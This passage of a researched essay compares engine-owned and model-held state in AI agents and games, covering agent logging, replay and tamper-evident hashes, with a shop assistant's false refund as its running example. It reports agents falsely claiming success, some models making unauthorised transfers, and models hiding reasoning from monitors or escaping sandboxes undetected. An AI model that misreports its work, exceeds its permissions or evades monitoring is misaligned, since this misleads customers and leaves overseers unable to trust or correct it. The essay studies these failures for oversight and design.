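The log shows that the shop recorded no refund, but not why the assistant announced one. The investigator could send the same prompt to the model again, but the reply may differ. Models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, and the provider may have updated the model since.

An investigator who has the log may still not have the exact prompt the model received. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system at Amazon whose append-only log is the agent's only memory of its sessions. A program uses this log to build the conversation sent to the model. It also adds short notes specific to that model but doesn't store these notes. Reproducing a request exactly therefore requires the log, the notes and the right version of the program.

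A more dependable method is to record every request and response when the call happens. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an event-sourced system called ActiveGraph that does this. Small functions react to new events, sometimes by calling a model, and write their results back to the log as events. ActiveGraph hashes each complete request, including the instructions, the model's name and the available tools, and records the response under that hash. During a replay, it returns the recorded response to any request with the same hash, without calling the model again.

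ActiveGraph also has a strict mode, which reruns the functions, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. A function that reads the clock directly would fail this test for the same reason it would cause trouble in Temporal.

In Nakajima's demonstration, the program researches three companies as possible investments. It produces 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and each claim in the final memos can be traced to the model request behind it. Two runs gave identical logs, but both took all their model and tool responses from recordings, so the result confirms that replay works but is weak evidence about live use. The recordings also take up storage, and Huang and colleagues still list storage as an open problem for their game.

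Replay has another limit that matters for refunds. If a payment tool wrongly reported success, the replay will faithfully return the same wrong report.

In *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), coding agents cannot write to the project's files. They submit proposals to an ordinary program, which checks the format and permissions before recording the events in a log. The program then writes the files and builds an overview of the project from the log. A separate command replays the log and compares the hash of the result with the stored hash.

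Dos Santos Filho tested the system on a small website, with 9 tasks and 49 events, and on a clinic dashboard, where four models produced 86 events over about 15 hours. Both passed the replay check, although the dashboard was only 62% finished. The validator rejected nothing in either project, so these trials don't show how well it would stop a bad proposal. The dashboard's log had no separate entries for file writes, on the grounds that a reader could infer them from the other events. This saves space, but an investigator would have to infer the steps that changed the project.

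### What a valid hash leaves out

Somebody who controls an entire log can alter an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested defences against this on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. A hash chain alone revealed an edit at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed the edit to the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding a hash for each batch of 100 entries revealed that edit too. Detecting a complete rival version of the log also required publishing the batch hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

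None of these measures reveals an action that never reached the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. The measures also don't ensure that an entry was true when it was recorded. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by altering a *harness*, the program that runs a model's tool calls and usually writes the record too. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

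Records can lose content without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for one, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record looked complete but was missing rejected replies, either for this reason or for one other.

Careful reading didn't reliably expose altered records. The most discriminating model reader noticed 49% of them and wrongly suspected 5% of clean ones, while panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Dai and colleagues also kept a second record outside the harness, at the points where the harness exchanged messages with the model and acted on its surroundings. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks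 they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

For the refund, the obvious second record is the payment company's, because the shop cannot rewrite it. The shop might control both its own ledger and its assistant's log.

### Investigating the missing refund

Several sequences of events could produce the same two conflicting accounts. The model may never have called the refund function, or it may have called it and ignored the refusal. The customer may have altered a screenshot. Or the payment company may have paid, and the shop's program may have crashed before updating the ledger, as in Temporal's example of the card charge.

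| Design | What the system's own records can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Engine-owned state | Whether the model requested a refund and how the engine responded | Whether the payment company paid just before a crash |
| Mixed design | Which change the model proposed and whether the validator accepted it | Whether an accepted entry such as "refund paid" is true |
| Model-held state | What the assistant wrote to the customer | Whether any money moved |

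The first two rows apply only if the developer also records refused requests, because a log of committed changes would not include a refused refund. The shop must also keep the conversation to have its own evidence of what the customer read.

With model-held state, the system's only record supports the customer. The contradicting ledger has to come from outside, for example from the payment company.

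Supporters of model-held state can fairly reply that a complete transcript is also a log. It is in order, can be append-only, and includes what the assistant told the customer, which a ledger lacks. If it includes tool calls and their results, it may also show that no refund took place.

But a transcript has no fixed rule for turning its sentences into a state. Two readers, or two runs of the same model, could work out different balances from it, as with the player's 50 gold. The sentence "I have refunded 120 dollars" looks the same whether or not a payment followed. The software that keeps the transcript can also shorten or change it, or leave out a refused reply, as SWE-agent did. Hashes and an outside copy would help an investigator detect later changes, but the investigator would still need a payment record to check whether the refund was paid.

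Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends deciding before an investigation which records would settle a claim and who writes them. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log lists three such emails for March, but the mail server's log shows four from the agent's account. The signature is valid, but it cannot show whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth email.

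Disproving the claim that the assistant announces only refunds it has made takes much less evidence than proving it. If the payment record is complete, one announced refund missing from it disproves the claim. To prove the claim, the shop would have to match every announcement to a payment. If the payment record for the hour of the announcement were lost, Zhao would call the case undecidable, because a lost record is not evidence that no payment occurred.

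### How often agents report success wrongly

False reports like the tent refund are common in tests. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, an airline's agent confirms a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

Advani found that the agent claimed success at the end of 45% of failed conversations on airline tasks, 47% on retail tasks and 3% on telecoms tasks. About 10% of all airline and retail conversations, including the successful ones, ended with a false claim. The labels rely on the wording of the agent's last message, but people who checked 200 failures agreed with them in 91.5% of cases.

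The rate may have been low in the telecoms tasks because the simulated customer could check the state independently, though Advani cautions that one group of tasks with only 15 false claims can't establish the cause. The rate also differed greatly between models, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%.

Asking another model to find the false claims worked poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of five judges scored 0.64. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done, so the sentence that misled the customer also misled them. A simple statistical classifier did better. If staff could review only 10% of conversations, the classifier would direct them to 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of its warnings would be false alarms. A program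 can check a claim as definite as a refund against the ledger before it sends the message.

Later models still make such claims. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of six text-based agents declared the task complete in at least 99% of these runs, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a forged message that it had succeeded. The message gave the agent some evidence for its report, but it finished without checking the order's status.

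Coding agents overstate their work in less obvious ways. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69% of the unfaithful claims it collected as overstatements of success. One agent wrote "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, although its code skipped required database indexes for some tables. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic measures false completion claims in its Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without checking them. OpenAI lists overclaiming among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6.

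### The model's explanation as evidence

An investigator could ask the assistant why it announced the refund, but the assistant would write its answer after the event, as the agents at PocketOS and Replit did. The reasoning a model writes before acting is better evidence because nobody has yet challenged the action, though it may still be a justification. Advani found that in the failed conversations where Qwen3-Max-Thinking claimed success, the model reasoned that its action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

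A model's written reasoning may also omit the step that decided the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release and measures how easily a monitor, often another model, can catch them doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), treats working out what happened in an incident as part of oversight, so the warning also applies to investigators.

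A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* ("AI has learned mental arithmetic and can evade monitoring?", 2026), gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work could also announce a refund without leaving a reason in the text. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but were less able to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

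Records of actions can also be hard to interpret. In 45% of its attempts to escape AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. The rate for earlier models was less than 15%. The version tested was a pre-release one with safeguards turned off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

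Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder, partly because its form varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to store it. A shop that has the reasoning should probably keep it. Although the reasoning cannot show that the payment company sent the money, it might show that the model misread a refusal as a success, which no ledger would show.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

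Even a correct record may not decide who has to pay. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot that contradicted its owner's published policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

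Moffatt bought two flights, applied for the reduction within the 90 days and sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay. It argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's misleading answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

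The tribunal calculated that the flights should have cost 979.48 Canadian dollars with the reduction. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36, so the damages were 650.88. With 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay 812.02.

Air Canada lost partly because it did not supply evidence. It relied on its contract terms but did not provide the relevant part, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the figure of about 380 dollars per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

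The linked page remained the correct statement of Air Canada's policy, and the tribunal made the airline pay because its chatbot had misstated that policy. The same reasoning could apply to the tent. If the shop owed the refund anyway, the ledger would help the customer by showing that it was unpaid. If the tent was returned too late for a refund, the shop might still be liable to a customer who read the false message and spent the 120 dollars on a replacement. A customer who did nothing in response would find it harder to show a loss. The Air Canada case was a small claim under the law of one Canadian province, so courts elsewhere may take a different view.

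### The logging duty in Article 12

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to build logging into them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as Zhao quotes it, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The rules for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028.

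Classification depends on what a system is for, so a game master or an assistant that only handles returns for a camping shop would normally fall outside these categories. A system that decides who receives an essential service could fall within them even if it used the same software.

Zhao criticizes Article 12 for requiring a system to record events without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. A provider might therefore meet the duty with a log written entirely by the agent's own harness. Dai and colleagues falsified this kind of record 28 times without breaking its hash chain.

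## What fixed rules cost in freedom for players and users

When an engine rejects a request that its designers didn't foresee, the user loses out. A player may want to open a bakery in the dungeon, or a customer may ask for something that none of the shop's functions can do. The size of the loss depends on how often people make such requests and what they would have gained if the requests had gone through.

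### A story in which the model invents actions

A developer can restore some of the freedom that fixed rules take away by letting a model write new rules during play. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, by Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, tests this in a story based on Little Red Riding Hood. The player is a hunter who must protect the girl and her grandmother from the wolf.

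The program stores the world as a set of facts, w, such as "hunter has rope". An *operation*, written η, is a possible change with three lists. Pre contains the facts that must already be true, Del the facts that stop being true, and Add the facts that become true. If every fact in Pre is also in w, the program calculates the new world:

Result(w, η) = (w \ Del) ∪ Add

It removes the facts in Del from w, then adds those in Add.

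When the player types a command, a model looks for an existing operation that matches it. If there is none, the model writes a new one. Suppose the hunter is at the cottage with a rope and the player types "I tie the door shut", which the story's authors never considered. The model might write this operation:

| | Facts |
|---|---|
| World before (w) | Hunter at cottage, hunter has rope, door is open, wolf in forest |
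| Pre | Hunter at cottage, hunter has rope, door is open |
| Del | Hunter has rope, door is open |
| Add | Rope on door, door is shut |
| World after | Hunter at cottage, wolf in forest, rope on door, door is shut |

The operation then stays available for the rest of the session. In the world-state transformations pilot, the model could only choose among three kinds of change that programmers had written.

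The program's check is weaker than it looks because the model writes both Pre and Add. If the model wrote an operation that required only "hunter in forest" and added "hunter has 50 gold", the program would accept it whenever the hunter was in the forest. This mixed design has the same gap as the validator that let a player claim 50 gold.

Invented actions can also break the story. If a scripted event requires the wolf to enter the cottage through an open door, tying the door shut with a rope makes that event impossible. Clerc and colleagues give the example of a hunter who kills the wolf too soon, which blocks the later events so that the story cannot continue.

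They compared three managers, the components that choose which operations to apply on each turn:

- The *open* manager accepts any existing or invented action whose conditions hold. On some turns it ignores the player's command and triggers a random event instead.
- The *repair* manager works the same way until no operation is possible. It then searches through events suggested by a model for a sequence from which the story can still reach its ending.
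- The *character* manager lets the player act first. Then each of the other characters, played by a model, triggers an event, proposes a new one or waits.

The researchers ran 100 sessions with each manager. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, played the hunter and did the interpreting and inventing for the managers.

| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Open | Repair | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player agency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
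| Manager's control | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author intent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Player agency is the share of the player's proposals that the manager applied unchanged. Control reflects how many of the changes were system events and how often an event overrode the player. Author intent combines the share of planned key moments that the story reached and the share of operations that the authors had written. Robustness combines the share of sessions that reached the ending and the share of turns on which the chosen operation succeeded.

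The repair manager brought 80% of sessions to the ending, compared with 52% for the open manager. Players had less agency as a result, because the repair manager takes over whenever the story is stuck. The character manager followed almost none of the authors' plan, although the scoring exaggerates this by counting every invented event as a departure from the plan, even one that suits the story.

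The player's agency was highest with the busy characters, although Clerc and colleagues had expected those characters to reduce it. The characters act after the player, while the open manager sometimes acts in the player's place. The gap between 0.44 and 0.68 therefore probably comes more from turn-taking than from how strict the rules are. A designer may be able to give players more agency without loosening any rule.

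The agency score measures only whether an action went through, so a player could score 1 while the other characters took the story in an entirely different direction. It is also unknown whether human players would feel freer, because no human played and the researchers tested only one story. All three managers used an explicit record of the world, so the comparison cannot show what players would gain or lose without one.

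### More structure and more sense of control

*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people compared two versions of ChatRPG, a single-player text role-playing game. The first version sends GPT-4 the conversation so far and a set of instructions. The model replies with the next part of the story, along with data that a program uses to update the saved game.

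In an early trial with eight players, the number of enemies or items sometimes changed, and the game master could fail to track an item that a player had just picked up. The researchers then built a second version with two model-based agents. The Narrator tells the story and must call a tool whenever a character's health changes. For a fight, it sets each side's chance of hitting and the severity of the damage with words such as "low" and "high", and the tool returns the result. The Archivist reads the narration and updates the saved characters and places.

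Twelve players aged 21 to 30, eleven men and one woman, tried both versions in a balanced order. They explored, talked to a character, fought an enemy and healed themselves, then filled in a questionnaire. The table shows six of the questionnaire's fourteen measures, and higher scores are better.

| Measure | First version | Second version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery | 0.68 | 2.33 | 0.004 |
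| Goals and rules | 1.35 | 2.39 | 0.018 |
| Immersion | 1.64 | 2.42 | 0.034 |
| Coherent story | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.040 |
| Story adapted to the player | 1.42 | 2.27 | 0.175 |
| Autonomy | 2.17 | 2.67 | 0.194 |

The second version scored higher on all fourteen measures, and Jørgensen and colleagues count nine of the differences as statistically significant. That count is generous because, with fourteen tests, some differences may pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. At most one of the nine would remain significant under the strictest common correction. Autonomy, the measure closest to freedom, rose slightly, so there is no sign that the added structure made players feel confined.

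The interview results were similar. On each of nine questions, between 6 and 11 of the 12 players preferred the second version. Many found the first version too permissive. One player felt "guard rails" in the first version and felt in control in the second. Another felt that a game master guided them in the second version, but that they had to guide the game master in the first. The first version also added things that players had not asked for. For example, one player only wanted to kick a ball, but the narration made the character trip. A few people who would rather read than make decisions preferred the first version for its long descriptions.

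Some of the limits players met came from OpenAI's content filters, not from either design. The filters interrupted fights that the game allowed, which frustrated some players.

Both versions in the study save the game in a database, and in both the model decides much of what goes into it, so the study does not compare a system that has an engine with one that has none. The second version also had different prompts, and the researchers suspect that the worked examples in those prompts improved performance the most.

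Firmer rules might still make players feel freer by letting them plan. In an ordinary game, a player can learn by trial and error that fire burns rope, then use this to plan an escape. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) uses the term "fluctuating agency" for games run by a model, because the model keeps changing what the player's actions can achieve and the player cannot see how. This can leave players unable to plan, even though they can type anything.

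Story authors noticed a similar problem in *Elsewise* (2026), a study of a tool for writing open-ended interactive stories. One said that a player "can play endlessly, but there is no plot progression", and did not consider the freedom to chat to be freedom in the game. Most players of CriticaLLM, the adventure game with a model as judge, also told Berlaimont and colleagues that their choices had only a slight impact.

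### The suspect who confessed too early

*Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to comparing an engine with model-held state. In the game, the player questions Adrian Gale, a suspect in a missing-person case, and tries to get a confession. Both versions of the game use Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024.

In the free version, a single model has the story in its prompt, and the conversation is the only record of the case. In the structured version, a program stores the facts as a tree and marks which ones the player has uncovered. One model call picks an available fact that fits the player's question, a second writes Gale's reply, and a third checks whether the reply revealed the fact. If it did, the program unlocks the facts beneath that fact in the tree. To move to the next phase, the player must select two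 facts that contradict each other. Gale can confess only after the fourth phase.

The 33 players spent 20 minutes with each version. They rated both on nine questions, including how well the suspect remembered earlier details and how he responded to their tactics. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests, but the recorded conversations differed much more.

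| | Free version | Structured version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an invention that damaged the case | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Players who obtained a confession | 10 of 33 | 0 of 33 |

Some players got Gale to confess by bluffing. One claimed that the police could track a GPS device that was not in the story, and Gale panicked and confessed. Another pretended to be Gale's lawyer and advised him to explain what had happened.

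Players rated both versions similarly for consistency, even though the free version invented nearly three times as much. They had never read the authors' story, so they could not tell a planned alibi from an invented one, and their similar ratings are weak evidence of similar quality. Ratings are better evidence about freedom, because players could judge whether Gale responded to their tactics without knowing the story. The structure made no clear difference there either.

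In the structured version, no player found more than three contradictions in the 20 minutes, so nobody reached the point at which Gale could confess. Nine players found none. Rahmati and Zhao treat the absence of confessions as a success, and for a mystery writer it is, but a longer session would be needed to show whether the rules kept up the suspense or made the case too hard.

The most common complaint about the structured version was that Gale volunteered facts nobody had asked about. The model had to include every fact the program passed to it, even when the fact had little to do with the question. Some players who wanted to role-play as a detective preferred the free version, because checking the board of facts felt like solving a mechanical puzzle. A developer could fix both problems without giving up the record, for example by letting Gale hold back a fact until the player presses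 him.

Two other differences between the versions could still have affected the ratings. The versions told different stories, to keep players from carrying answers from one to the other, and only the structured version had the board of facts.

A smaller study also found that players may not notice the structure behind a conversation. In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025), ten people played a spoken detective game with tightly and loosely worded prompts, and the study found no reliable difference in their experience. Both versions relied on prompts, so the study did not test an engine. In a later test judged by a model, a more structured prompt made the interviewer who guides the player more stable but the suspects less believable. If that holds for human players, a game could use strict rules for characters who hand out tasks and looser ones for characters who lie.

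No published experiment appears to have had people play otherwise identical games with engine-owned and model-held state. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a 72-person experiment that varied whether generated items had a function in the game and whether characters' dialogue responded to the player. That experiment bears on whether players value consequences, but not on whether the engine or the model should record them.

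Huang and colleagues were designing a closer test in June 2026. Each person would play three 20-minute sessions with a model that has only a character description, and three with the full system and its checked record. Both conditions would use the same model and scenario, with at least a day between them. Several sessions matter because missing gold does little harm until the player comes back to spend it. The full system also divides the work among several models, so even this test would not isolate the effect of the record.

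### When no tool covers the request

A player who can't open a bakery can explore another corridor, but a customer may have no alternative when a rule blocks a request. Suppose someone who is about to travel asks the camping shop's assistant to leave a tent with a neighbour, but the delivery function accepts only the customer's own address. The request is reasonable, and a human clerk might write a note for the driver.

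The assistant can refuse, misuse another function, claim to have arranged the delivery, or pass the request to a person. Only refusing and passing the request to a person are safe. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the program answers requests outside the system's scope with a fixed refusal and leaves the business records unchanged. In its customer-support example, the rules also block unsupported credits, bulk deletions and legal promises. This protects the records, but a customer who deserves an unusual credit gets the same answer as one who doesn't.

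Without such a rule, the model has to recognise that it lacks the right tool. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one group of pairs, the model had every tool it needed for the first task but lacked a necessary one for the second. It passed only if it carried out the first and either declined the second or asked the user about it, so a model that refused everything would score zero.

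The average score on these pairs was 67%, the highest of the eight kinds of problem in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7% and GPT-4o 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the missing tool in every pair where they had completed the ordinary task, while GPT-5.5 did so in 78% of such pairs. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so recognising a missing tool may soon be a minor problem.

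However, the failures can be expensive. In some runs, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers even after acknowledging that a verification tool was missing. Across the whole test, the models were no more likely to hold back on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only asked for information, so a developer who wants extra caution before a payment has to build it into the payment function.

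A model sometimes does part of a job and reports that all of it is done. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests how consistently agents behave and how well they detect their limits. *TRACE* (2026) describes a task from this kind of test, in which a driver asks an in-car assistant to close the windows and defrost the windscreen. The car's policy requires the assistant to set the fan to level 2, point the air at the windscreen and turn on the air conditioning, but the researchers had removed the fan control. The ordinary agent skipped that step and reported that the defrost was active, while an agent with a set of learned skills detected that the control was missing and declined.

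Declining follows the policy, but a driver with a fogged windscreen might prefer weak airflow to none. An engine that treats the three settings as one transaction rules out this compromise. A developer could allow it by adding a partial defrost function that always reports which step is missing.

*Policy as Code* (2026) gives a rough idea of what is lost on such tasks when the code is stricter. Its system puts a model inside a program that checks which tools exist and stops the model from using a value marked as unknown. The organisers of a competition based on *CAR-bench* ran 30 hidden tasks three times each.

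| | Coded system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Successful attempts | 57 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| Consistency of success across the three attempts | 92.5% | 80.4% |

The frontier model could handle more of the tasks, but the coded system was more likely to repeat a success, so the total number of successful attempts was almost the same. For a car or a bank, consistency is probably worth the lost tasks, since users can learn what works and developers can see what is missing. The comparison covered only 30 tasks and used different systems on each side, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the code.

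A human agent can handle some of the requests that no tool fits. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the policy for a fictional bank's assistant requires it to offer a transfer to a human agent when a problem is outside its capabilities, but only as a last resort. If the assistant can solve the problem itself, a customer who still wants a person has to ask four times. Rules like this save staff time, but they work badly when the model misjudges what it can do, because the customer then has to keep asking to reach someone who can help. The shop's traveller would be better served by an assistant that offers a transfer as soon as the delivery function rejects the neighbour's address.

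### Firms that moved to fixed flows

Many companies have accepted these limits. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a "key industry shift" from open-ended conversations between agents to explicit workflow graphs. The developer decides which steps may follow one another, and the model makes smaller decisions within them.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of its 20 case studies. In its wider survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams had deliberately restricted their agents to keep them reliable. These findings are evidence of what developers trust, which may differ from what customers would choose.

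In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured what a fixed flow adds by testing two kinds of customer-service agent on 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. They work at Observe.AI, which runs such systems for call centres. One agent received the whole procedure and all the tools in a single prompt. The other received one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and a program chose the next step from the result. The table gives GPT-4o's scores, where 1 is perfect.

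| Situation | Whole procedure in one prompt | Program controls the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The program made almost no difference when everything went well, but it helped when something went wrong, because the single-prompt agent often carried on without a result or detail it needed. With the program in control, the smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.649, while GPT-4o with the single prompt averaged 0.564. All the models tested are now old.

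However, the scoring favours fixed flows. A conversation scores zero if the agent makes one extra tool call or makes the calls in a different order, even if this would have helped the customer. Another model played the customers and followed a planned route through the procedure, so nobody asked for anything like a delivery to a neighbour. Balaji and colleagues report that the design handles more than 6,000 real calls a day, which shows that it is practical, but they don't say how many callers wanted something the flow could not provide.

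Salesforce, which sells business software and an agent product called Agentforce, is the best-known company to change direction. Holmes and McLaughlin reported the change in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. The company is moving Agentforce towards simple, rule-based automation and limiting the use of generative AI in some cases, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, who explained that models are random and tend to ignore specific instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions.

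Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, reports that Salesforce considers it an oversimplification to say it has lost faith in language models. On its website, the company describes agents that use language models to understand what a customer wants and then carry out critical actions through fixed logic. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can trust models to interpret requests but not to carry out critical actions, as Rasa does.

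Cygnus Alpha, a commentary site, gives an example from Vivint, a home-security company that uses Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers. Vivint had instructed the agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes the agent did not send one, and there was no error message. A program that sends the survey whenever a conversation ends would fix this, and customers would lose no freedom, because the instruction left the agent nothing to decide.

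## Whether stronger models make a separate engine unnecessary

A better model might never skip Vivint's survey, and a program that sends it would then be unnecessary. Supporters of model-held state extend this reasoning to engines in general, which they see as temporary aids for models that still make mistakes.

The history of AI gives them some support. Programmers once wrote grammar rules for machine translation and formulas for judging chess positions, and systems that learned from examples or practice later did better at both. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this pattern "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. But although DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced hand-written chess strategy with strategy it taught itself, ordinary code still held the authoritative state of the board and enforced the rules.

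### How fast models are improving

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

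The growth rate of models' time horizons seems more certain than the length of those horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the horizons that Naam extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

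Half the time is also far too seldom for a bank balance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, but that METR expects a similar trend there. A rough calculation gives an idea of the gap. If a model fails at a constant rate per hour of work, and h is its 50% horizon, it finishes a task of length t with probability

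P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

With h = 27 hours, the probability falls to 99% at about 23 minutes. Another year of tenfold growth would raise that time to almost four hours. The case for a separate engine may therefore not last if it rests only on models making mistakes.

The horizon measures record-keeping only indirectly, though. A model working on a software task can save files, run programs and test the results, so part of its success comes from ordinary code. The models in EnvSimBench had no such help and got most of the changed records wrong. GPT-6 Astra's lead in tracking hidden values on GlobeBench is more direct evidence for the supporters.

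*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models are weaker at tasks where success depends on judgment than at tasks where a program can check the answer. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. A program can check a balance, so training should quickly make models better at working one out. Whether a bakery suits the dungeon has no checkable answer, but a mixed design already leaves that decision to the model.

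### A model that never makes a mistake

A model that always worked out the correct new state from the text it received would make no wrong updates, and the state would not drift as long as every relevant fact stayed in the context window. But if the software had cut the passage about yesterday's purse, even this model could not know about the 50 gold. The system would still need to store the facts outside the context window, though it could use a plain file with no rules.

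Even a model that always calculates correctly could sell an airline's last seat twice, because two calls could read the same record before either updates it. Something has to put the requests in order. One model could handle them one at a time, but at two seconds each it would serve only 30 customers a minute, and a database can check record versions far faster. The airline therefore still needs the part of an engine that controls commits, though it could do without coded fare rules.

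Even if the model is perfect, an outsider who relies on the record, such as a tax inspector, cannot verify that. The shop might have edited the transcript or changed the prompt. With an event log and published rules, the inspector can recalculate the balance on another computer. Doing the same with a model would require the same model, the same prompts, and settings that make its output repeatable, and companies rarely release their best models for others to run. The inspector would still want an outside record, since the shop could falsify the event log too.

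A perfectly accurate model would be harder for users to mislead. It would not give in to flattery or obey an instruction hidden in a product review. But if a customer sent a convincing forged receipt, the model could reason correctly from it and still grant a refund the shop does not owe. So the shop needs a source of facts that the customer cannot write to.

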